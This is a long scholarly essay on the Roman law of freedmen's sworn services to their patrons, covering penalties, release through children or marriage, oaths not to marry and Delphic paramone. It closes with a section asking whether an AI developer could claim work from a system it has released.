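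The difference mattered most to a freedman who nearly kept his promise. Suppose Hermes works for nine days and misses the tenth. On a strict reading of the stipulation, he owes twenty sesterces because he has not given ten days. If the praetor treats the promise as one of services, Hermes owes four sesterces, the value of the missed day.

But the freedman could lose by this solution too. If he missed all ten days, the work was worth forty sesterces, twice the penalty. Paul thought the freedman could not limit his payment to twenty by arguing that the patron himself had valued the work at that figure. The freedman should not complain that the stipulation was unfair and then rely on the part of it that suited him.

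Paul's answer is logical but a little hard on the freedman, who may have had no say in the wording. The patron had written the figure into the stipulation himself, and the praetor had just protected him from the consequences. It would have been reasonable to hold the patron to that figure.

The case also shows that the size of the debt mattered little. Twenty sesterces would hardly have frightened anyone, and Paul's second question makes sense only if the penalty could be lower than the value of the work. The praetor still refused to enforce the penalty as a money debt. Patrons were not supposed to turn services into cash anyway, and a penalty clause would have been an easy way to do it.

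### When the patron collected anyway

A freedman might not know about the defence, or might be too frightened to use it. Modestinus adds a penalty for the patron in such cases (38.1.32). The freedman is not liable for money he promised as a burden on his freedom, and a patron who makes him pay it loses the right to claim a share of the freedman's estate against the terms of his will.

Suppose Hermes pays Vettius the 10,000 sesterces. Hermes later dies with no children and leaves his estate of 40,000 to a friend. Normally Vettius could claim half, or 20,000. Because he collected the forbidden debt, he gets nothing from the estate and is 10,000 worse off than if he had not collected it. If the estate is worth only 6,000, he loses a claim to 3,000 and is still 7,000 ahead, unless someone makes him return the money.

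The penalty therefore worked best against the patrons of rich freedmen. Its great advantage over the defence was that Hermes did not have to stand up to Vettius in court. His friend could raise the point after Hermes died. The law similarly punished a patron who made a freedwoman swear never to marry. According to Perry, he lost his rights as patron, including the right to inherit if she died without a will.

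### What a patron could still obtain

The jurists judged a promise by its purpose because the amount would have been a poor guide. A rule against large debts would have covered the doctor's 50,000 sesterces, which may have been a fair price for a man who could earn it back, but not a small debt that a poor man could not pay. Ulpian's definition also covers promises in any form and to anyone, so a patron could not escape it by changing the words or naming a friend as creditor.

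But purpose is hard to prove. Paul's rule about the price of freedom protected a master who would not otherwise have freed the slave, and almost any patron could claim this. If Vettius and Hermes had spoken alone, Hermes would have had only his own word that the manumission was a gift. A patron who had already decided to free a slave could still have insisted on a "price" before the ceremony.

It is also unclear what happened if a patron freed a slave as a gift, asked for money afterwards, and really meant to collect it. Neither Ulpian's definition nor Paul's account of burdening freedom covers him, because he would claim the money whether or not the freedman offended him. Pomponius mentions without objection a freedman who promises a fixed sum to a needy patron in return for his freedom (38.1.12). A needy patron would have wanted the money, so this may be an honest demand, but it may also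 depend on the freedman's duty to support a patron who fell into poverty. If sincere demands were valid, a patron was safer collecting a debt promptly, since delay could make it look like a threat.

Even a genuine debt could keep a freedman obedient. If Hermes owed 10,000 sesterces as the price of his freedom and could not pay, Vettius could decide from month to month whether to sue him. Hermes would have the same reason to please him as if Vettius had invented the debt. The praetor could have prevented this only by refusing to enforce the price, and then fewer owners would have freed slaves on credit.

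The biggest weakness was that a patron's threat to sue could work without a lawsuit. A patron who never meant to collect the money lost nothing when the praetor refused to help him do so. The freedman would go on obeying as long as he believed he owed it. The defence protected freedmen who knew about it or had friends who knew some law, but it must have done much less for the rest.

Stagl gives two explanations of why jurists who owned slaves protected freedom at all. On a Marxist view, such protections were a narcotic that made slavery easier to bear and did nothing to end it. He favors the other view, that the jurists thought slavery was contrary to nature and were gradually improving the condition of slaves. Stagl is writing about disputes over whether a slave should be free, however, and the defence of burdened freedom does not support either view very strongly. Paul's reasoning is more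 practical. He thought it unjust for a master to lose both his slave and the price, but he saw no reason to let a master who had freed a slave without payment keep control of him through a debt.

The jurists never applied this reasoning to services themselves. A freedman who had sworn to give a thousand days could not know when his patron would call for them. If Vettius left the days unused for years and then demanded sixty in a row because Hermes had offended him, he would come very close to doing what Ulpian condemned. Owing services was less dangerous than owing money in one respect, since Hermes could always meet the demand by working but might never have 10,000 sesterces. Still, at four sesterces a day, a thousand missed days would have cost him 4,000 sesterces. No jurist in Digest 38.1 says that a patron lost his days by waiting.

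## How the debt ended

A freedman could clear his debt by working the days he had promised, or he could be released from it for having children. Under the emperor Augustus, two marriage laws, of 18 BC and AD 9, penalized citizens who stayed unmarried or childless and rewarded those who had children. Tilson (1986), in *Augustus and Law-Making*, attributes the release from services, one of the rewards for freedmen, to the law of 18 BC, the *lex Iulia*.

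### Two children, or one aged five

Under a rule Paul quotes in Digest 38.1.37, a freedman who had two or more children of his own in his legal power no longer owed his patron services, gifts or anything else he had sworn or promised in return for freedom. A single child was enough once it was five years old. Read literally, the rule would also cancel a price he had promised for his freedom, but the excerpt discusses only services.

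Suppose Vettius frees Hermes at thirty-five, Hermes swears to give a thousand days, and Vettius calls for fifty a year. If Hermes has his second child at thirty-eight, he has worked 150 days and no longer owes the other 850. If he has only one child, born when he is thirty-six, he is released at forty-one, when the child turns five, after working 300 days.

A Roman father had this power only over the children of a valid marriage. If Hermes's partner was still Vettius's slave, their children were also Vettius's slaves and did not count. A patron who freed a man but kept his partner enslaved might therefore keep the man's services. Freedwomen gained nothing from the rule, because mothers had no legal power over their children.

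The law also excluded anyone who had been an actor or had hired himself out to fight wild beasts. The Latin, which Tilson prints, has a singular "him" here, which fits the freedman much better than his children. On that reading, a freed actor whose patron sent him to perform for friends would have owed his days of labor however many children he had. The 1932 translation instead applies the exclusion to the children, so that a son who went on the stage would not count.

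The jurists were mostly generous in counting a freedman's children toward his release from services. Julian let him count a child who had died, even toward release from services that his patron imposed after the death. Pomponius considered a freedman who lost a child, promised services, and then had another child. He thought there was even more reason in this case to count both children and release the father.

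The release cancelled days the freedman had already missed as well as future ones, and Julian applied it even during a lawsuit. Suppose Hermes has missed ten days, worth forty sesterces, and Vettius is suing him. Hermes owes nothing if his second child is born the day before judgment, but he owes the forty sesterces if it is born the day after, because the judgment has turned the services into a debt of money.

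A child born after the freedman's death did not release his heirs from the debt. Paul explains that the release had to begin with the freedman himself, and nobody can be released after death.

The release also protected the freedman's surety. The law's words covered only the freedman, but Paul followed its purpose. The release did not help someone who had taken over the debt in the freedman's place, although such a person could use the defence of burdened freedom. This stricter rule is reasonable, because a promise that burdened freedom was objectionable from the start, while a promise of services was valid until the child arrived. By then the freedman had handed the debt to someone else and had nothing left to cancel.

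Paul also distinguished two cases in which a patron used the services to pay his own creditor. Hermes's children still released him if he had first promised the days to Vettius, who later transferred them to the creditor, but not if he had made his original promise to the creditor on Vettius's instructions. In the first case, the creditor had taken over a debt that could end at any time, and he could have asked about Hermes's family before accepting it.

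### Marriage with the patron's consent

A freedman's marriage did not affect his services until he had children. A freedwoman's marriage could suspend hers at once, but only if her patron was a man who had consented to it.

Hermogenian, a jurist who wrote around AD 300, gives the rule for a freedwoman's marriage in Digest 38.1.48. A male patron who consented to the marriage lost her services, because she ought now to serve her husband. The same was true of his son, grandson or great-grandson. A patroness who consented kept the services, and so did a male patron's daughter, granddaughter or great-granddaughter. Hermogenian reasoned that a married woman could properly work for another woman.

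Perry thinks the jurists objected to a wife's owing service to two men, and that the impropriety probably concerned her sexual honor. Perry argues convincingly that lack of time was not the problem. A wife who had time to work for a patroness had time to work for a patron, and nothing in the texts suggests that the two asked for different work. Hermogenian makes no exception for craft services, which also supports Perry's view. Even if a patron had a freedwoman weave cloth for a neighbor and never saw her, she would still have been working because he had the right to command it.

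The patron had to approve the marriage. Perry notes that the Latin verb means actively agreeing rather than merely not objecting. If the patron was a child, Ulpian required his guardian to confirm the consent. A patron who approved only after the wedding also lost his claim to the work. But if the marriage turned out to be void, he could go on demanding it.

Suppose a freedwoman owes two patrons five hundred days of work each and marries with the consent of one. According to Paul, the other can still demand his five hundred days. If her husband dies ten years later, the patron who consented probably regains the right to demand his days, since the second-century jurist Terentius Clemens reports that almost everyone allowed this once the marriage had ended.

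Celsus allowed the patron to sue for days of work that a freedwoman had missed before her wedding, which Perry takes to mean that he could claim their value but not the work itself. In the 1932 translation, Celsus is discussing a woman who married without her patron's consent. That makes his answer less useful for marriages with consent, because a patron who had not consented could claim the later days as well. On either version, marriage cancelled less of the debt than having children did, because children also cancelled the missed days.

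A freedwoman needed her patron's approval for an older form of marriage that placed her under her husband's legal power, and for any new marriage if she had been married to the patron himself. Otherwise she could marry without his consent, but she still owed him work unless he gave it. This rule is hard to reconcile with Hermogenian's reason, because if it was improper for a wife to serve another man, it was just as improper when her patron had not approved the marriage. Perry concludes that the jurists were reluctant to deprive a patron of services against his will. A patron who was owed many days of work therefore had a good reason to withhold his consent.

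### Age, concubinage and rank

Paul says that a freedwoman over fifty did not have to perform services for her patron (38.1.35). He gives no reason, and Perry finds no similar rule for men.

The age of fifty probably comes from the marriage laws, on which Paul was commenting. According to *Augustus and Marriage Legislation*, the ban on inheritances for unmarried people ended at fifty for women and sixty for men. Fifty was evidently the age at which the state stopped expecting a woman to have children. This explains the choice of age better than it explains why she was released from work, since releasing her at fifty could not raise the birth rate, and perhaps the lawmakers thought she had done enough.

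A freedwoman also owed no services while she was her patron's concubine or wife, and Valens says that he could not sue for them in either case (38.1.46). Concubinage was a recognized, monogamous union, common where a man's rank made marriage unsuitable. The jurists thought it respectable for a patron and his own freedwoman.

A freedwoman who married her patron no longer owed him a fixed number of days of labor. She could leave him, but she could not then marry anyone else without his consent. Ulpian thought that the same should apply to a concubine who left her patron against his will.

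Finally, Pomponius says that a freedwoman's debt ended by operation of law if she rose to a rank at which it was no longer fitting for her to work for her patron (38.1.34), so she did not need a defence from the praetor. A freedman whose status rose generally owed more dignified work instead.

Waldstein thinks a freedwoman would most likely have risen in this way by marrying a man of high rank. Perry infers that the jurists were protecting the husband's standing more than hers. If Waldstein is right, the rule had the odd result that a freedwoman needed her patron's consent to be rid of the services if she married a baker, but not if she married a man of high rank.

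### Oaths not to marry

These rules gave patrons a reason to keep their freed slaves single. A married freedman might soon have two children and owe no more work, and his children could also displace his patron as heir. (On estates of more than 100,000 sesterces, the law of AD 9 gave the patron a share unless there were at least three children.)

Some patrons therefore made freed people swear not to marry. The *lex Iulia* released freed people from such oaths if they wanted to marry lawfully. The 1932 translation wrongly says that the law "permitted" the oath. It follows the main manuscript of the Digest, which has *permittitur*, but Tilson prints the editors' correction, *remittitur*, meaning that the law cancelled the oath. The correction must be right, since a law meant to encourage marriage would hardly have allowed patrons to forbid it.

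Under the *lex Aelia Sentia* of AD 4, a patron who made a freed person swear not to marry or have children lost all rights over that person, including any services, and so did the patron's children. According to Paul, a patron who allowed such an oath was as guilty as one who compelled it, but he was not penalized if his son had extracted it without his knowledge. Terentius Clemens wrote that if someone in the patron's power made a freedwoman promise not to marry without the patron's consent, the patron broke the law unless he released her.

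Patrons evidently tried narrower oaths. Ulpian held that a patron could make a freedwoman swear not to marry unlawfully. But the patron broke the law if he made a freedman swear not to marry for a certain time, or to marry only a woman the patron approved of, or only another of the patron's freed slaves. Julian allowed a patron to make a freedwoman swear not to marry until her children reached puberty, because this did not condemn her to permanent widowhood.

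It is hard to see why Julian's time limit was acceptable if Ulpian's was not. Julian's freedwoman already had children, and her patron could have argued that he was protecting them from a stepfather. But about twelve years of compulsory widowhood might have left her too old to have more. Ulpian's view fits the purpose of the law better.

A patron could make a freedwoman swear to marry him, provided he intended to marry her. If he only wanted to stop her from marrying someone else, Julian treated the oath as a fraud on the law, and the patron was as liable as if he had made her swear never to marry.

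### Money instead of work

The *lex Aelia Sentia* also punished patrons who made their freedmen pay money in place of services. In the Italian study *La lex Aelia Sentia de manumissionibus*, Bisio concludes that such a patron lost his rights as patron.

Terentius Clemens explains in Digest 40.9.32 that the law let a patron accept such payments but not bind the freedman to make them. If Hermes paid his patron Vettius voluntarily, Vettius suffered no penalty. This left a gap, since a freedman who feared his patron might well offer to pay. The jurists allowed for fear when they discussed promises that burdened freedom, but Clemens does not mention it here.

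A patron could also give the freedman a choice between work and money. Paul approved a promise of a hundred days' work or five gold pieces for each day, because the freedman could always do the work (37.14.6.1). Clemens agreed, but reported a warning from an older jurist, Octavenus, that a patron who only ever wanted the money broke the law even if his stipulation was nominally for services.

A gold piece was normally worth 100 sesterces, so Paul's figure of five gold pieces would have cost the freedman 500 sesterces for a missed day, when a day's copying might be worth four. Hardly anyone would have chosen to pay. But Paul says only that the promise did not break the law of AD 4. The praetor might still have refused to enforce the money part, since he had refused to enforce a penalty of just twenty sesterces for ten days.

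Imperial rulings in the Code of Justinian are stricter. In Code 6.3.1, the emperors Severus and Antoninus told a freedman called Romanus that he had to perform the services imposed on him. Patrons and freedmen commonly agreed on a payment instead, they said, but a patron could not claim it unless he was poor and needed support. Another ruling (6.3.7) forbids patrons outright to take payment for services. Under a third (6.3.3), an owner who had been paid by an outsider to free a slave had to return any money he then took from the freedman in place of services.

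The ban seems to conflict with Julian's permission to hire out a freed actor or physician. Bisio thinks the law covered both hiring a freedman out and making him pay, and agrees with the earlier scholar Pierre Jaubert that the jurists narrowed its scope. In Julian's exceptions, the patron could not otherwise use the work, or the freedman had asked for the arrangement. Under the promises that Paul and Clemens allowed, the freedman could clear the debt by working. So a patron could end up with money, as long as he had not denied the freedman the chance to work instead.

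That does not explain why a rich patron broke the law by hiring out a freedman whose work he could have used himself, since the freedman worked one day either way. Bisio suggests that constant unpaid work for strangers would have kept freedmen from starting families. This is plausible only if patrons who hired out their freedmen demanded more days from them than patrons who wanted company. They may well have, because a patron could still use more fees after he had enough companions.

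### Who benefited

Bisio argues that the law of AD 4 was meant to help freedmen establish families rather than to protect them for their own sake. The best evidence is Paul's ruling that a patron who makes a castrated freedman swear not to marry is not liable, because the law concerns only people who can have children. The ruling is slightly weaker evidence than it looks because, as Bisio notes, a castrated man could not legally marry anyway, so the oath took nothing from him. But Paul's stated reason concerns children rather than the freedman's right to choose a wife.

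The release of fathers from their services needed no consent from the patron, and it cancelled even the days a freedman had wrongly failed to work. It let Augustus reward parents at no cost to the treasury, because the patrons bore the loss. The *lex Aelia Sentia* also took the services away from a patron who did not support his freedman. Bisio suggests that this saved public money too, since Augustus had excluded freedmen from the free grain.

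A concern with births explains the rules on marriage and rank less well. A freedwoman who married no longer owed services to a male patron, whether or not she had children, but she still owed them to a female patron. That distinction makes sense only if the jurists were thinking of her honor and her husband's.

Freed people benefited from these rules, but nobody seems to have asked what they wanted. Perry points out that some enslaved women would surely have given up marriage in exchange for freedom, but the law did not let them. An owner had to either free a woman with her right to marry intact or keep her as a slave, so the protection left a woman worse off if her owner chose to keep her.

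### What a released freedman still owed

Freedmen released from services still owed their patrons respect (38.1.41). In the same passage, Papinian also comments on supporting a patron in need, apparently to protect freedmen from patrons who pleaded poverty just to harass them.

Tilson, drawing on the historian Susan Treggiari, thinks Augustus let patrons prosecute ingratitude to correct a balance that the praetors had tipped toward freedmen. Ulpian later listed the punishments. A freedman who failed in his duty got a light penalty and a warning, one who insulted his patron went into temporary exile, and one who attacked him went to the mines.

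Respect could also involve work. Paul calls a freedman ungrateful if he refuses to manage his patron's property or to act as guardian to his patron's children (37.14.19). Callistratus gives looking after the patron's business as an example of a duty service. Hermes, who had two children and owed no more days of work, could refuse to do more copying for Vettius but might be prosecuted for refusing to manage Vettius's property.

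## What is known of services in practice

Hermes and Vettius are invented, and many of the freedmen in the jurists' cases probably are too. Nobody knows how many real freedmen swore to work for their patrons, how many days they usually promised, or how often a patron sued. Almost all the evidence comes from lawyers, who were more interested in awkward cases than in common ones.

### What legal arguments can show

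Schermaier (2023) points out in *The Position of Roman Slaves* that legal texts seldom describe a slave's position directly. Most deal with disputes in which a slave happened to be involved, so historians have to infer the social background from the ruling and the reasons for it. They have to do the same with texts on freedmen's services. Julian's case of the freedman with patrons in two towns shows that he thought competing demands were possible, but not that any freedman ever faced them.

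The numbers in these cases are even less reliable. Koops finds slave prices in 133 excerpts of the Digest, and the price is almost always ten. Ten was evidently a lawyer's round number, and ten days of services may be one too. Celsus may have chosen a thousand days only because the number divides evenly between two patrons.

The emperors' rulings are better evidence, because in them the emperors answered questions from real people. Koops cites five that bear on services, dating from 204 to 224, and uses four of them to show when a patron had no right to services, as in one case where the slave's freedom had a price. Since people asked about such cases, some patrons were presumably demanding work they were not owed. In the fifth ruling, addressed to Romanus, the emperors remarked that patrons and freedmen commonly agreed on a payment instead. This is the closest we have to a statement about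 frequency, and it would be an odd remark if hardly anyone owed services. But we cannot estimate how many people did from five rulings over twenty years in a whole empire.

### Counting the bargains

Koops also counts the terms on which slaves in the Digest became free.

| Terms | Excerpts in the Digest | An example from outside it |
|---|---|---|
| A price | 190 | The freedman in Petronius's novel who paid 1,000 denarii |
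| Services after manumission | 101 | Cicero's letter about the oath |
| A fixed term or age | 87 | The epitaph of Ericthonius, who died at twenty-eight and was due to be freed at thirty |
| Settling accounts | 66 | The will that freed Cronion |
| No condition | 45 | The scholar Lenaeus, whom Pompey freed for nothing because of his learning |

Services make up about a fifth of the total, but that share doesn't measure how many freedmen owed them. Justinian's compilers gave services a separate title, Digest 38.1, and its fifty-one excerpts presumably supply about half of Koops's 101. The count therefore partly reflects how they arranged their material.

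Koops's evidence for services is all legal, while the evidence for prices is much broader. Slaves in Plautus's comedies try to buy their freedom, and papyri from Roman Egypt record actual payments. For accounts, the jurists discuss what looks like a real will, which freed an accountant called Calenus if he had kept his accounts diligently.

Inscriptions provide little evidence of the services freedmen performed. Few state whether a freedman paid for his freedom, and the Romans wrote deeds of manumission on perishable materials. According to Garnsey (1998), in *Independent freedmen and the economy of Roman Italy under the Principate*, the surviving inscriptions also overrepresent freedmen and the better-off craftsmen and traders. A freedman proud of his shop had little reason to record on his tombstone the days of work he had once owed his patron.

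### Why owners freed slaves

Koops begins by asking, as the historian Keith Hopkins did in 1978, why the Romans freed so many slaves. Slaves were expensive, and many of the men whose ages we know became free between thirty and forty, with years of work ahead of them. Some owners acted out of gratitude or affection, or wanted to marry the woman they freed. Koops doubts that these motives explain why owners regularly freed men so young.

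He answers that owners collected a slave's value in stages. An owner let a skilled slave keep part of what he earned. The slave worked harder and needed less supervision because he hoped to buy his freedom with his savings. When he had saved enough, the owner took the price, bought a replacement and became the freedman's patron. When the freedman died, the patron often took part of his estate. The patron's share of the estate also explains why an owner might let a freedman keep any savings left over after he had paid. The freedman could use them as capital for a business, and some of the profits might eventually come back to the patron's family.

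In this scheme, services replaced the price of freedom for slaves who had no savings. Koops considers the patron's most important right to be his claim to the freedman's estate, rather than to his work. He distinguishes six ways of becoming free. In five of them the patron could claim against the freedman's will, but he could claim services in only one, when he freed the slave during his own lifetime and without payment.

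One of those five is open to question. According to Ulpian's text as it stands in the Digest, an owner who took money for freeing a slave lost this claim. Koops prefers an imperial ruling of AD 210 that let the owner keep it, and notes that scholars generally amend Ulpian's text. The point matters to Koops's argument because selling a slave his freedom was a much worse bargain if the owner lost a share of the estate by it.

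### What the days were worth

By the estimates that put the price of a slave at between 250 and 1,000 days' wages, a promise of ten days' services would have been worth roughly 1 to 4 percent of that price, and a promise of a thousand days would have covered the price of at least one replacement.

Food, illness and the birth of children could all reduce what a patron collected below this value on paper. Even so, the idea that a person could work off the price of his freedom was realistic. A law of AD 408 required a captive whom someone had ransomed from the enemy to repay the ransom or work for five years, which is 1,250 days at 250 working days a year.

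A rich freedman's estate was worth far more to his patron than his services. The doctor Merula had 800,000 sesterces, so a patron entitled to half would have received 400,000. A thousand days of service at a copyist's rate of four sesterces a day were worth 4,000, and even if a doctor's day was worth ten times as much, the total was only 40,000. A poor freedman's services were worth more than his patron's share of his estate. If he left 2,000 sesterces, the patron's half was 1,000, the value of 250 days of copying.

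### Profit or loyalty?

Historians have argued more about how slaves usually became free than about services, but the usual route to freedom largely determines how many freedmen could have owed services.

In the 1970s Hopkins and Géza Alföldy argued independently that slaves commonly bought their freedom out of their savings. Georges Fabre made a similar case for the Republic. Roth (2010), in *Peculium, freedom, citizenship*, reports that this view was not widely accepted, because the evidence was too thin for a general claim and most scholars thought slaves' savings were too small. Keith Bradley, for example, thought that many slaves needed the money to live on. Hopkins based his case partly on more than seventy references in the legal sources, but admitted that counting references was risky. The same caution applies to Koops's longer list of references.

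Roth nevertheless revives the argument for one group, contending that slaves freed during their owners' lifetimes typically paid for their freedom out of their savings. If she is right, and Koops is right that paying a price ruled out services, then most of the people who might have owed services had paid instead, and services were the exception.

That is hard to reconcile with the emperors' remark to Romanus, or with the praetor's decision to publish an action for services. "Typically" may be too strong, since the slaves who left evidence of their savings were the successful ones. Or the rule against taking both a price and services may have been looser before Hadrian, a period for which the evidence of the rule is weaker. Either explanation would allow for a fair number of freedmen who owed services, but we can't work out how many from either.

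Henrik Mouritsen plays down both payment and services. In his view, owners freed slaves they trusted, often quite young, and expected them to remain useful out of loyalty and because they still depended on their patron's support. A patron whose loyal freedman ran his shop had little need to set a day for services and threaten to sue. Koops objects that Mouritsen makes manumission both very common and very selective, an implausible combination. The objection is fair as far as numbers go, but Mouritsen's view does help explain why a patron might have a freedman swear to perform services and then seldom demand them.

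Koops and Mouritsen both give sworn services a modest place, but for opposite reasons. For Koops, patrons profited mainly from the price of freedom and the freedman's estate, while Mouritsen places the main value of freedmen in trust. Perry adds a benefit that accounts would not record, since freedmen enlarged the retinue that displayed a patron's importance.

Schermaier groups Waldstein, who wrote a book on services, with scholars who read the limits on masters as signs of a humane spirit in Roman law. Schermaier objects that when the jurists called a solution "humane", they usually meant that it softened a rigid old rule. If he is right, the rules about rest and food are weak evidence of how kindly patrons behaved.

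Services were probably a minor matter for rich patrons, but they may have been important to small slave owners, the patrons we know least about. Koops notes that outside the elite most slave-owning households had only a few slaves, who often worked beside their owner. If Vettius had freed his only trained copyist, fifty days of services a year would have kept a fifth of the man's labor in the shop.

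### Staying on at Delphi

We know much more about the terms of freedom at Delphi, in central Greece, because people there had them carved in stone. *Manumission with Paramone* counts about 1,000 of these inscriptions, which record over 1,200 manumissions between roughly 200 BC and AD 100. The owner sold the slave to the god Apollo on condition that the slave be free, and the slave usually supplied the money. A Syrian woman called Sosipatra, for example, was sold for three minas of silver (300 drachmas) and could then do what she liked and go where she liked.

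In roughly a third of the known cases, the slave also had to stay and serve the former owner. This duty, called *paramonē* ("remaining") in Greek, sometimes lasted a set number of years but more often until the former owner died, according to *Response to Rachel Zelnick-Abramovitz*. A contract of 165 BC, translated on the website Attalus, required a woman to serve until her owner's son married.

Rubinstein's *Penalties in Delphic Paramone Clauses* studies 328 documents that impose such duties, of which 256 (78 percent) include a penalty for failing to perform them. Some allow the former owner to flog the person or tie them up, and 51 allow someone else to carry out the punishment. The other 72 documents may not have been more lenient in practice. Zelnick-Abramovitz notes in *Women and Children in Delphic Paramone-Clauses* that the inscriptions were summaries or versions of written agreements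 kept elsewhere, so some penalties may not have been inscribed.

One of these contracts concerns Kallo, a girl born in the house of Polya, who was probably an elderly widow. Kallo's freedom cost two minas, but she still had to stay with Polya until Polya died and carry out every order she could. If Kallo disobeyed, Polya could punish her as she wished, but only "as a free woman", which may have ruled out flogging. Rubinstein finds this restriction in only one other Delphic text.

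Most scholars have thought that people in Kallo's position were half free and half slave while they served. *Manumission with Paramone* argues that they were slaves until their service ended. On this reading, the words "on condition that she be free" refer to her future freedom. In several dozen contracts, the sale to the god failed if the person did not stay and serve. In an especially clear contract from Naupaktos, on the Gulf of Corinth, the slave Philoxenos had to serve his owner Mikkion for life, and the sale became binding only when Mikkion died.

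This interpretation is persuasive for contracts like that one. It fits Kallo's less well, since Polya had to punish her as a free woman during the years when, on this view, she was still a slave. The drafters may not all have understood these contracts in the same way.

### A condition and a debt

A Roman freedman who owed services was in a much stronger position than most people who had to stay on at Delphi. He was already free, and his manumission did not depend on finishing the work, although serious or repeated ingratitude could still lead to re-enslavement. He owed a number of days and had the rest of his time to himself. If he missed a day, his patron could recover only its value in court, and a patron who whipped him risked being sued.

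Kallo's owner received two minas for her and also kept her labor. Under the Roman rule as Koops describes it, Polya would have had to choose between the money and the labor.

Roman owners could also make service a condition of freedom, usually in a will. The wills in the Digest free slaves after terms of one to fifteen years, and some require a number of days of work instead. The person remained a slave until he finished, but the heir could not cancel the arrangement, and if the heir stopped him from finishing, he became free at once. Alfenus was asked about a slave who had paid money instead of working, and answered that the payments did not count toward the condition. A freedman who owed the same days under oath could have paid their value instead of working and would still have been free.

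## Whether a developer could claim work from an AI system it has released

A Roman patron could sue for services because his freedman was a free person who could owe a debt. No AI system has that legal status today, so a developer's claim to work from a system it has released is hypothetical. But lawyers writing about AI have borrowed a good deal from the Roman law of slavery, and philosophers disagree about whether it would be wrong to build intelligent machines that want to serve people.

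### What release would mean

AI companies say they "release" a model when they put it on the market or publish its weights, the numbers it learns in training and needs to run. Neither is much like manumission. A company that sells access to a model still owns it, runs it, and can change it or switch it off. A company that publishes the weights can no longer control other people's copies, but each copy is still a thing, and whoever runs it controls it.

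For a release to resemble manumission, the developer would have to give up ownership and control, and the law would have to let the system hold rights and owe debts of its own. A Roman slave whose owner abandoned him became an ownerless thing rather than a free man (Deibel 2021, *Back to (for) the Future*). A developer that simply disowned an AI system would leave it in much the same state.

No country appears to recognize this kind of release in 2026. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems*, found that the law treats AI systems as objects wherever it has ruled on them, and they say that nobody can emancipate an object. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, thinks that most legal systems could make an AI system a legal person but none has to, and that all should refrain for now. Saudi Arabia gave "citizenship" to a robot called Sophia in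 2017, but Chesterman treats this as a publicity stunt. Idaho and Utah already have laws against AI personhood, according to *The stakes of AI moral status*.

There may be a way round this. *Human Indignity* (2018) reports that the law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that anyone can give a computer program legal personhood by putting it in control of a limited liability company. If that works, the company could promise the developer a hundred days of work, and the developer could sue for them. But the company would be the debtor, the AI system would still be a thing, and the developer would have an ordinary commercial claim.

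Alexander and colleagues distinguish persons that the law creates, such as companies, from persons whose existence it recognizes, such as human beings. Recognition as a human being brings basic rights, including freedom from slavery. A developer's claim to a released system's work would raise no special problem if the law treated the system like a company, but if the law treated it like a freedman, the developer would have to explain why the claim was not a remnant of slavery.

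### What writers on AI have taken from Rome

Most of these writers were interested in who pays when a machine makes a bad bargain or causes harm. An early example, SCL's *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome*, compares slaves with programs that buy and sell for their owners. Both could do business but could not sue or be sued.

*Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence* (Heine and Quintavalla, 2023) gives the fullest account of the Roman rules. It describes six actions that the praetor granted to people who had dealt with a slave. A master was liable in full if he had ordered the particular transaction, or if he had put the slave in charge of a ship or a shop and the business fell within the terms of the appointment. If the slave was trading with his *peculium*, the savings his master let him keep, the master was generally liable only up to the value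 of that fund. Another action made the master liable for whatever he had gained from the deal. A master who knew that his slave was trading with the fund had to share it equally with the other creditors if it ran short.

Other writers have concentrated on the *peculium*. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a "digital peculium", under which an AI agent would need registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might do. Heine and Quintavalla think the focus on the *peculium* is too narrow, and that the useful lesson is that the praetors developed several remedies over time, for different kinds of business. They also warn against copying Roman law directly, because slaves were thinking and feeling human beings and could do far more than AI systems could. The gap in abilities has narrowed since 2023, but the difference in kind is still a serious objection to copying it.

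All these rules concern slaves who had not been freed. Deibel comes closest to discussing services. She mentions that freed slaves undertook to work for their patrons, and suggests that an AI system with legal capacity, if one ever exists, would be a "quasi-libertinus", or something like a freedman. Its patron would be its operator, manufacturer, data trainer or designer, depending on the relationship. She is concerned with who would continue to control the system rather than how much work it would owe.

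Roman law would have recognized fewer patrons, because someone who had only taught Hermes to copy books had no claim to his services. On that approach, a firm that had trained a system for its owner would have no claim to its work when the owner released it.

A developer might also want to release a system to avoid liability for the harm it causes. Chesterman warns that if a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an accident victim to seek damages from the car, which might own nothing. A developer that released a system but kept a claim to its work would escape liability and still get some of the labor. A rule modeled on the Roman action for a master's gains could keep the developer liable for harm, up to the value of the work it received, for as long as it was receiving work from the system.

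Chesterman calls the comparison between freeing slaves and recognizing machines "powerful but perilous". It can trivialize what enslaved people achieved, and it encourages people to assume that anything that behaves socially is a moral agent. Deibel adds that tracing modern law back to slavery is no reason to adopt slavery as a model. These cautions matter more for services than for liability, because borrowing the law of services requires supposing that an AI system can be freed. Borrowing the *peculium* requires only accepting that slaves and AI systems both act for an owner without having legal standing.

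### If AI systems are only tools

The computer scientist Bryson rejects that supposition in *Robots Should Be Slaves*. She argues that a robot can be a servant without being a person, that it is right for people to own robots, and that it would be wrong to let anyone believe robots are persons or to build robots that are owed personhood.

On her view, a developer could not have a claim against the system itself, any more than a carpenter could have one against a chair. A developer that sold a robot and wanted to use it for ten days a year would have to put that in its contract with the buyer.

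This correctly describes present law. Whether it remains correct depends partly on whether every developer takes Bryson's advice, and on whether anyone could tell if one had not. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, expect experts to disagree for a long time about which systems are conscious. They recommend that developers not build a system when it is unclear whether it would deserve the same moral consideration as people. They therefore share some of Bryson's practical advice, although they think machines could have a right to such consideration.

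The arguments about a developer's claim matter only if someone does build such a machine.

### Costs, gratitude and price

A developer might say that it should recover what it spent on the system. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza 2015) describes a hypothetical robot with human-like intelligence and feelings that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. By the developer's reasoning, if the owner frees the robot, it should work off the $1,000.

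Roman law gives little support to this argument. A buyer who had agreed to free a slave got no services from the freedman, even though he had paid for him. The cost of an AI system is also hard to define. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a system and runs a million copies of it. Each copy's share is $1,000, but a developer that frees one copy and keeps the other 999,999 loses almost nothing.

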